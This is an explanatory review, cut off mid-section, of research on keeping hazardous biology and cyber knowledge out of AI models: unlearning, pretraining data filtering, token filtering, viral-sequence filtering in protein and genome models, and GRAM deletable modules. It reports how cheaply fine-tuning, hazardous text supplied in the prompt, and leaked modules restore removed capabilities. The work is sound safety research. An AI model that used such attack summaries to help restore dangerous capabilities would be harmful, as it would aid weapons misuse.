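In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with gradient ascent, to push the model away from medical knowledge while it learned everything else. At a billion parameters, retraining this model to match an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as retraining a model trained only on filtered text. Models trained only on filtered text are in turn harder to retrain than models unlearned after training. A developer has to plan the removal before training begins, so the method can't fix a model that already exists.

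### The forget set as a hazard

Most of these methods need a forget set, and someone could use the same texts to teach a model the material. To build the biology set for WMDP, experts had to pick out the papers most relevant to misuse.

The biology set has about 24,500 entries, according to *WMDP Benchmark*, an online list of the project's files published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where several of the benchmark's authors worked. People who want the papers must fill in a request form from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also worked on the benchmark. They must give their name, their institutions and everyone who might have access, and academics must name the researcher in charge. They must also agree not to share the data without permission.

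This restriction is fairly light. According to the form, applicants should send an email if the data hasn't arrived within 24 hours, which leaves little time to check who they are. The papers also come from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the restriction mainly protects the experts' selection of papers, which would still save a malicious person a good deal of expert work.

The questions are public, and researchers have already used them to retrain unlearned models. Li and colleagues filtered the questions so that they would add little risk on their own, but the questions could still help someone recover more dangerous knowledge that a model retains.

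Restricting access to a forget set helps more when unlearning removes knowledge than when it only hides it. If the knowledge is only hidden, people may be able to regain most of it with little effort and without the forget set, as Łucki and colleagues found for RMU. If it is gone, an attacker has to teach it to the model again, which makes a ready-made collection much more valuable. Better unlearning methods would therefore give developers more reason to guard their forget sets, while methods that need fewer labelled examples, like UNDO, would reduce the amount of material they need to guard.

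## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Most unlearning methods leave much of the targeted knowledge in a model's weights. Filtering avoids this by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, but the developer must find that material among hundreds of millions of documents before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered out biology related to weapons, then tested whether further training of the filtered models could give them the missing knowledge. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

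### A blocklist and a classifier

The filter had to use little compute because it had to process the whole training set. Its first stage checks each document against a blocklist of terms common in hazardous papers. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compiled the list from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data.

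The rest can go to a second stage, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is about hazardous biology. The classifier is a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. In a simplified example from the paper, it lets through a reminder to cover your cough so that you don't spread pathogens, even though the reminder contains a blocked term, but rejects a text about the steps needed to create a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they set the threshold at a probability of about 1%. With a threshold of 50%, the two stages together would have removed less than 1% of the documents in the main phase of training.

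Training had two phases: 500 billion tokens of general web text, then 50 billion tokens that included more high-quality and specialist text. The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The "weak filter" did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed only 4.96%. To keep the amount of science about the same, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved.

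Filtering added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training, even with both stages in use throughout. It took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

### What the filtered models didn't know

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and no chat training. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version could correctly answer half of the public WMDP biology questions, and used the rest of their compute to compare filters.

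They also found that someone who knows no biology can score 46% on those questions by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions, which doesn't show the model the options side by side. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

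| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, fill-in | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the fill-in questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they lost only about half of their advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may be skill at taking multiple-choice tests. The researchers suspected this when another of their attacks worked on the multiple-choice questions but not on the fill-in ones.

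The filtered models kept their general ability. The weak filter seems to have improved it, but almost all of that gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The gain is more likely due to the replacement documents, or to chance, than to the model knowing less biology.

The blocklist came from the same papers as the WMDP questions, so the scores show what filtering can do when a developer knows quite precisely what to look for. A developer worried about some other danger might not have 24,000 papers that experts have already picked out.

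### Teaching the models what they had missed

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filter would hold up in an open-weight model by fine-tuning their models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which, much like RMU, trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the fill-in questions. Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as circuit breaking under fine-tuning.

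They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The model with circuit breaking soon recovered its hazardous knowledge, so it must have kept that knowledge in its weights. The filtered models' scores didn't change, which is good evidence that they lacked it.

### Answers supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. They had never learned the facts, but they had learned to find an answer in a scientific passage, and no filter aimed at biology would remove that ability.

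Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely solved this problem, because circuit breaking disrupts the model's handling of hazardous text, whatever its source. The combination also resisted other attacks better than either safeguard alone. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract.

Filtering is least effective when a user can easily find the dangerous information with a web search. If the information is scattered across obscure papers, the user has to know what to look for, and the filtered model will be less help with that.

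### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In the same month, Anthropic researchers published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared six ways of detecting it. The most accurate was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of what counts as harmful, but this was too expensive to run on the whole training set. They instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, which was almost as accurate.

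Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on documents that Claude had written, because they had no labelled real ones. When they combined the small classifier with the Claude method, which had scored best on those documents, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. If so, developers can't fully judge a filter until they have trained a model on the filtered data.

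With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

share remaining = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code or natural science. Results in maths were noisier.

A fall of 2.9 points sounds much weaker than the result in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the tests differ. The same calculation for the multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance* gives a reduction of 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one. Anthropic's unfiltered model had also learned little of the material, so there wasn't much to remove. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning or a helpful prompt would restore what the model had lost.

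It is unclear how much filtering achieves in larger commercial models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which studied OpenAI's gpt-oss models, found that reducing the biology data did not clearly lower their biology scores.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard each text whole. A news report on the war in Syria might include two sentences about a skin disease spread by sand flies. The filter must either discard a lot of harmless text or let the model learn some medicine. Such fragments add up across documents. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents in their experiments on medical knowledge.

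The hard part was labelling the tokens. Billions of words are too many to label by hand, and a word list is unreliable because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's activations down into features that people can describe. They found about 600 features related to medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already marked as medical. The second rule lets the filter catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

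This method was too slow for the full training set, so they used it to label about 10 million tokens and trained a small classifier on most of them. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token. It still makes mistakes, but they found that even a poor classifier can filter well if the developer sets a low threshold and accepts losing more of the harmless text.

Replacing the medical tokens with a placeholder worked better than loss masking, in which the model reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them. This is probably because a model can learn something about a word just by reading it in context.

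The largest filtered models wrote fluent nonsense about medicine, including one answer that described bone cysts as a kind of bacteria. Rathi and Radford then retrained the models on medical papers until they could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The table compares how much text this took for the filtered models and for a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU.

| Safeguard | Retraining text needed, relative to RMU |
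|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, replacement | 13 |

Document filtering was therefore only slightly harder to undo than unlearning, whereas *Deep Ignorance* found it more than ten times harder to undo than the best alternatives. In a similar test by Glarou and Jaggi on models with about a billion parameters, undoing document filtering took about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, and undoing token filtering took 230,000. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 300 million tokens.

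Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers defined recovery. Both medical studies measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which can improve quickly as the model picks up the vocabulary and style of such papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions about specific facts, which a model has to learn more or less one by one. The models also differed in size and training, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The number of tokens a filter withstands means little without a description of what the model still couldn't do afterwards.

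### Leaving viruses out of protein models

Language models can also learn from biological sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. Scientists use these models to predict how a protein will fold or how a mutation will affect it. The same abilities could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Because developers usually release the weights, filtering is one of the few safeguards available.

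In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere tested how well filtering works. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein language models. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of about 50 million sequences. A narrower one removed only the viral proteins, or 0.9%.

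Protein models offer a cleaner test of filtering than language models do. A database records which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers didn't need a classifier to guess which proteins were dangerous. They also trained an unfiltered model at every size, so they could measure exactly how much filtering reduced performance.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved quickly on viruses as they got larger and the filtered ones didn't. This was clear when Maiwald and colleagues had the models rank mutations by their effects and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the correlation between the two rose from the smallest to the largest models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

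| Proteins | Gain without a filter | Gain with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models got almost the full benefit of greater size on ordinary proteins, but only about a third of it on viral ones. Developers hope for this kind of selectivity, and it agrees with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering medical text had more effect on larger models. But Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

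The effect varied widely between viruses, and most of the average drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models predicted retroviral sequences best, so their performance had the most room to fall on that family. For the family that includes influenza, filtering lowered the correlation by only 0.018. A developer who looked only at the average could easily assume that the filter had weakened the model on flu as well.

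The researchers easily restored the lost performance by training the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. Even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring the ability to rank mutations would cost only about $16 to $23 at the same rate. The retrained models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones.

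Recovery cost more in larger models because they had more to regain. At 650 million parameters, it cost about $15. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but recovery still cost less than $80 in their largest model, which is about a fifth of the way from 650 million parameters to the size of many openly released language models.

Some of the ability came back without any viral data. Training the largest filtered model to predict laboratory measurements on non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral ones from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filter still made a difference. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. This result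 suggests that they partly can for viral proteins.

### Testing a filtered genome model

Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA and RNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues built a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure how much protection this gives, described in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). They tested the version with 7 billion parameters.

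They first fine-tuned the model on some viruses and tested it on others. When the test species belonged to the same genus as the training examples, 50 steps were enough for the model to predict that species' genome about as well as the harmless sequences in its original training data. This took less than an hour on one H100, or about $3 at Maiwald and colleagues' price.

The model's knowledge of a virus was harder to restore using more distant relatives. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, 1,000 training steps improved the model's predictions by about 20% in one family of viruses, but 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. So someone who wants to restore this knowledge needs sequences from fairly close relatives.

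Evo 2 was also poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses, with a correlation of 0.034. After about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one chip, the correlation rose to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out viruses.

Wei and colleagues got almost the same result, 0.159, without changing Evo 2, by fitting a probe to predict each mutation's effect from the model's activations. They conclude that Evo 2's hidden layers already contained the relevant knowledge, despite the filter.

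The probe may exaggerate how much Evo 2 knows, because it learned from 5,600 mutations whose effects were already known. A control used the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1, a text model not trained on genomes. Evo 2 scored 53% higher, which puts Llama's score at about 0.10. Much of the probe's success may therefore come from the known examples, and the rest from Evo 2's own knowledge. Evo 2's advantage was 77% in a test of how deadly flu strains are to mice, but that test covered only 369 examples.

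It is also hard to tell how much effect the filter had. As Maiwald and colleagues note about an earlier fine-tuning study, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. Their own experiments avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about filtering in general.

These results don't make Evo 2 a practical weapon. Wei, Siegel and Henderson point out in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable malicious use. The experiments show that people can undo much of the filtering, but the ability they recover is still weak.

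### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They base this on O'Brien and colleagues' report that their own attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips for four fine-tuning runs. Maiwald and colleagues put the longest kind of run at close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

Filtering gives strong protection only relative to other safeguards. If 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost $50, the few hundred steps that defeat most other safeguards cost a dollar or two. Filtering raises the price more than tenfold, but almost anyone can still afford it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

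Maiwald and colleagues treat the attack as enough to restore the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues say their models largely withstood it. Full recovery may therefore cost more than $50, but even $500 of computing would be a minor expense for anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon.

The estimate leaves out the cost of the data because it assumes that the attacker already has a suitable collection of papers. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting one to be the real obstacle. They think a good dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. The experts' selection of the WMDP papers seems to matter. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had rated most hazardous, it learned less than it did from the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. Nobody has measured how much less effective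 an attack would be with a cheaper dataset.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* may give real protection against someone with a rented chip and no training in biology. It gives much less against a group with its own virologists, who could choose the papers themselves, though such a group needs the model less.

Most of the sequences that developers filter out of the training data for protein and genome models are in public databases, already labelled by species, so an attacker who wants to fine-tune a model on them pays for little besides computing. Some people may not know how to fine-tune a model, but that is becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language models can now help people remove the safeguards from open-weight biological models, and that filtering slows or deters attackers rather than stopping them.

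Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them. One of their results makes controlling the data look more practical. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. Knowledge of one family didn't readily carry over to another, so restricting new data on a few dangerous families might protect against their misuse without holding back research on other viruses. This restriction would do little about sequences people have already downloaded.

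## Building in modules that can be deleted

Filtering the training data produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted a model with expert knowledge of virology for a vetted laboratory, and a model without that knowledge for everyone else, would have to pay for two training runs. Gradient routing is an attempt to get both models from one training run by confining what the model learns from certain texts to certain weights, which the developer can later delete.

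### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, the algorithm computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error, and uses it to adjust the weight. Gradient routing adds a mask, *m*, which depends on both the weight and the text. In its simplest form, the update is

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − *ηmg*,

where *w* is the weight, *g* is its gradient and *η* sets the size of the step. A mask of 1 lets the weight learn from the text as usual, and a mask of 0 freezes it.

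Suppose the learning rate *η* is 0.01 and the model has just read part of a virology paper. A general weight of 0.50 has a gradient of 2, and a weight of 0.30 reserved for virology has a gradient of 3. Ordinary training would change them to 0.48 and 0.27. If the general weight has a mask of 0, it stays at 0.50 and only the virology weight changes.

The general weights still help make the prediction when they are frozen, so the virology weights need to learn only what the general weights can't supply. This doesn't include English grammar, so deleting the virology weights should leave the model's grammar intact.

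### The versions of 2024 and 2025

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and noticed a useful side effect. In one experiment, they routed what a model learned from the word "California" to a single position in its activation vectors. That position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, even though they hadn't routed those words.

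They call this effect absorption. They propose that labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved weights, and that these features then help the model predict related unlabelled text. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the subject. If this is right, a developer doesn't need to find every dangerous document.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write about forests. They added extra neurons, routed words from the forest stories to them during training, and then deleted those neurons. When some forest stories had no label, this removed more of the ability than filtering labeled stories out of the training data, but it also did more damage to the model's other stories. When every forest story was labeled, filtering was the hardest method to undo.

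They also routed 20 words related to virology, such as "herpes" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the reserved neurons damaged the model on all kinds of text, so they repaired it with a little general training. They then retrained it on two of the hazardous biology papers collected for WMDP. Its loss on other papers from that collection was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on general text.

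The damage to general text arose partly because this version blocked the signal that passes backwards through a layer's activations, which also disturbed learning in earlier layers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking), which computes all the gradients normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero. SGTM does this in every layer. The earlier version covered only some layers, so more of the target knowledge ended up in the general weights. SGTM also switches off the reserved weights for some of the ordinary text, so that the model learns to work without them.

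To measure how much a model still learns outside the part meant to be deleted, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the part meant to hold Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This share was smaller in larger models, but they tested none larger than this one.

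SGTM also removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 for a model that had unlearned biology through RMU. A model trained without the biology articles took 325 steps, so removal by SGTM was about as durable as filtering the data. SGTM made general training about 5% less efficient.

SGTM was less effective at preserving the knowledge for people who need it. Before the deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Biology articles could update only the weights reserved for biology, which were a tiny part of the network. Letting those articles also update some of the shared weights helped a lot, and the next version made this adjustable.

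### How GRAM divides a model

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) comes from AE Studio, a software and research company, working with Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe it as a way to make several versions of a model in one training run. They add extra neurons to every feed-forward layer, in one group for each dual-use subject. The groups for a subject, taken across all the layers, form its module. The output of a layer is

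*h*<sub>out</sub> = *E*<sub>core</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub>(*h*) + …

Here *h* is the layer's input, *E*<sub>core</sub> is the ordinary feed-forward layer, and each other *E* is one module's part of that layer. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Deleting a module has the same effect as leaving it off permanently.

When the model trains on virology papers, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from every batch of these papers (a batch is the group of texts used in one training step), but the general weights learn from only some. They were frozen for 70% of the specialist batches in the experiment on children's stories and for 50% in the larger experiments. On general text, the general weights always learn, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on too,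 so that the model learns to work both with and without modules.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure performance by how long an ordinary model would have to train to predict a subject equally well. Their baseline is a standard model trained on all the data. If *L*(*s*) is its loss on a subject after *s* training steps, then *L*<sup>−1</sup> converts a loss back into a number of steps, and the compute ratio is

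CR = *L*<sup>−1</sup>(loss of the model being tested) / *L*<sup>−1</sup>(final loss of the baseline).

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.0 on virology. A GRAM model without its virology module has a loss of 2.3, which the baseline reached after 10,000 steps. The compute ratio is 10,000 / 20,000, or 0.5. A model with a ratio of 1 matches the baseline, and one with a higher ratio beats it.

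Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which it can learn from other texts, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the model's knowledge of virology is gone. A model trained on filtered data is a better comparison, because it shows how well a model can predict the subject without having seen the specialist texts.

### Children's stories

The first test used two million artificial children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four of the topics their own modules in a model of 26 million parameters. The table compares this model, with all four modules turned off, to a model trained without the stories on those four topics.

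| Topic | Compute ratio: filtering | Compute ratio: GRAM, modules off |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Aliens | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Past eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All other topics | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Deleting a module gives results very close to those of filtering the training data. In one example story, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound. With the aliens module on, he finds a small glowing alien outside, and with it off, he sees tiny robots working in the fields. But neither method had much effect on stories about past eras, presumably because the model could learn most of what they contain from other stories.

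Roland and colleagues also varied how often the specialist stories could change the general weights.

| Share of specialist batches that update the general weights | Other topics | Topic with module on | Topic with module off | Module off, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

More sharing between the deletable module and the rest of the model makes the full model better for trusted users, but it also leaves more of the module's knowledge in the version everyone else gets. A developer has to choose how much sharing to allow before training.

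### Four dual-use subjects

For the more realistic test, models with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp is harmless but rare enough to represent specialist code.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt. Filtering required five separate models, one trained without any of the four subjects and four trained with one subject each. For LoRA, which uses small low-rank adapters like those in SCALPEL, they trained a model on the general data, froze it, and trained an adapter for each subject. MaxEnt, an unlearning method for finished models, maximises the entropy of the model's predictions on the unwanted text, spreading probability as evenly as possible over the next tokens. Training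 on other text helps preserve the model's other capabilities.

They also tried to restore the missing subjects by adversarial fine-tuning on 512 passages per subject (about half a million tokens). The table gives compute ratios averaged over the five versions.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
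| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt looked best before the attack but was by far the worst after it, so it had mostly hidden the knowledge. Deeb and Roger found the same pattern with RMU. GRAM resisted the attack nearly as well as filtering and used a fifth of the training compute.

GRAM did better on the subjects it kept than filtering did, possibly because it had learned from all four subjects and knowledge of one helped with another. The comparison isn't quite even, because GRAM trained on the specialist texts three or four times as often as their share of the data would imply, to make up for a technical flaw that weakened the modules.

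LoRA did about as well as GRAM and is much better known. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their test favoured LoRA, because small adapters may not be able to learn everything in a much larger specialist dataset.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. It had lost nearly all its Lisp, but on cybersecurity papers it still did as well as a baseline three quarters of the way through training. The LoRA model had a similar pattern, so the cause is probably the data. The researchers had taken Lisp out of the general code, but they describe no similar step for the web text, which must contain a good deal about computer security. The general weights were trained on that text, and deleting a module can't remove what they learned.

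### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the test at seven model sizes, training the larger models on more data. In these runs they kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

| Parameters | Removed: filtering | Removed: GRAM | After fine-tuning: filtering | After fine-tuning: GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
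| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both methods removed more capability, relative to the baseline, as the models grew. This agrees with the results on filtering medical text and viral proteins. Larger models without a module were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, but the baseline improved even faster with size.

The growing resistance to fine-tuning also offers only limited reassurance. The attack always used half a million tokens, equal to about a fifth of the smallest baseline model's training data on each subject but only about 0.2% of the largest's. The results therefore apply to an attacker with a small, fixed collection of papers. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore the knowledge, as with filtering. They also trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

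### Sixteen models in one

Each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently, so there are 16 possible configurations. A fifth module would double that to 32. Filtering would need a separate training run for each configuration.

This is useful only if the modules work together, and GRAM never trains with more than one module on. With all four on, its compute ratio fell only from 0.99 to 0.95 for virology and from 0.96 to 0.90 for general text. Switching on all four LoRA adapters lowered the ratio more, from 0.95 to 0.78 for virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 for general text. This smaller loss is one of GRAM's two clear advantages over LoRA. The published results cover only the versions with no module, one module or all four, so the ten versions with two or three modules remain untested.

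GRAM worked with up to 20 modules in the children's stories. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divide a model much more finely in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. In a billion-parameter model, they treat each of about six million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Each article uses 500 shared neurons per layer and its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000, so the selections can overlap without being identical. Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived.

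Keeping information that also appears in other sources suits a publisher who wants an article removed, but weapons knowledge should be removed even if it appears in many papers. A developer could instead treat a whole subject as one source. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the Harry Potter books, and the removal resisted retraining that undid ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

### When half the labels are missing

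GRAM's other advantage over LoRA appeared when Roland and colleagues hid half the labels in the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. With filtering and LoRA, they had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the model learned the dual-use subjects from it. With GRAM, they switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained all the weights on it. If absorption works, the virology module should learn most of the unlabelled virology.

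With all the modules deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the dual-use subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, while the other two stayed at about 0.85. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

This may be the best reason to prefer GRAM to filtering, since no developer can label billions of documents perfectly. But the experiment chose the missing labels at random, whereas real classifiers make systematic mistakes. A classifier trained on formal papers might miss every forum post about the same subject, and absorption may work less well on text that looks different from the labelled examples. The experiment also tested only the version with every module deleted, so it is unclear how useful the modules were to someone allowed to keep them.

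### Who gets the modules

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a company that vets a biosecurity laboratory before giving it a model with the virology module. Other users get the same model without the module. Companies already restrict some whole models to vetted customers, but GRAM would let them restrict one subject at a time.

This largely answers the objection that removal hurts defenders. But the dangerous knowledge still exists, whereas a company that filters it out of its only model has no such knowledge to guard. Safety then depends on the company recognising impostors, preventing theft of customers' accounts, and protecting its weights. A thief who copied the full model would have every module working without any fine-tuning. The laboratory's version still needs refusal training and monitoring, because a jailbreak could work on it,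 as on any other model.

A company could also delete the modules before releasing a model's weights publicly. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a company newsletter, reports that Amodei pointed to GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

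Deleting modules before release should protect an open-weight model about as well as filtering does, but a company that keeps the deleted modules for its own customers also risks leaking them. A module is small, at 49 million parameters in the 800-million-parameter model, and fits the public weights exactly, so anyone could put a leaked one back.

A model with a module deleted can probably still use dangerous information in the prompt, as a filtered model can. Shilov and colleagues expect this of SGTM. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, someone answered this objection by pointing out that the developer of a closed model can monitor users' prompts. Monitoring doesn't help once the weights are public.

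### How far GRAM is from use

The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. The researchers judged all the models by how well they predict text, so nobody has shown that deleting a module stops a model from completing a dangerous task, or that a model with the module turned on is good enough to help a virologist.

None of the models had instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. If a company trained its assistant on answers about virology without freezing the general weights, some of the knowledge could move into them. The company would probably have to keep routing its data during every later stage of training.

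GRAM also requires developers to choose the dangerous subjects before training, and a subject that overlaps heavily with ordinary science may not fit in a module. GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's Claude models, and the company is "not sure it ever will be."

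## Released models with deliberately limited skills

No Claude model uses GRAM, but Anthropic has tried simpler ways of limiting one skill, attacking computer systems, in several released models. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its two open-weight gpt-oss models, then tested how dangerous other people could make them. These releases are better evidence of what happens in large commercial models than the experiments on filtering and modules, which used models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. They are weaker evidence of why it happens, at least in Anthropic's case, because the company has published no comparison with a matching model trained without the limits.

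### An attempt to reduce hacking skill

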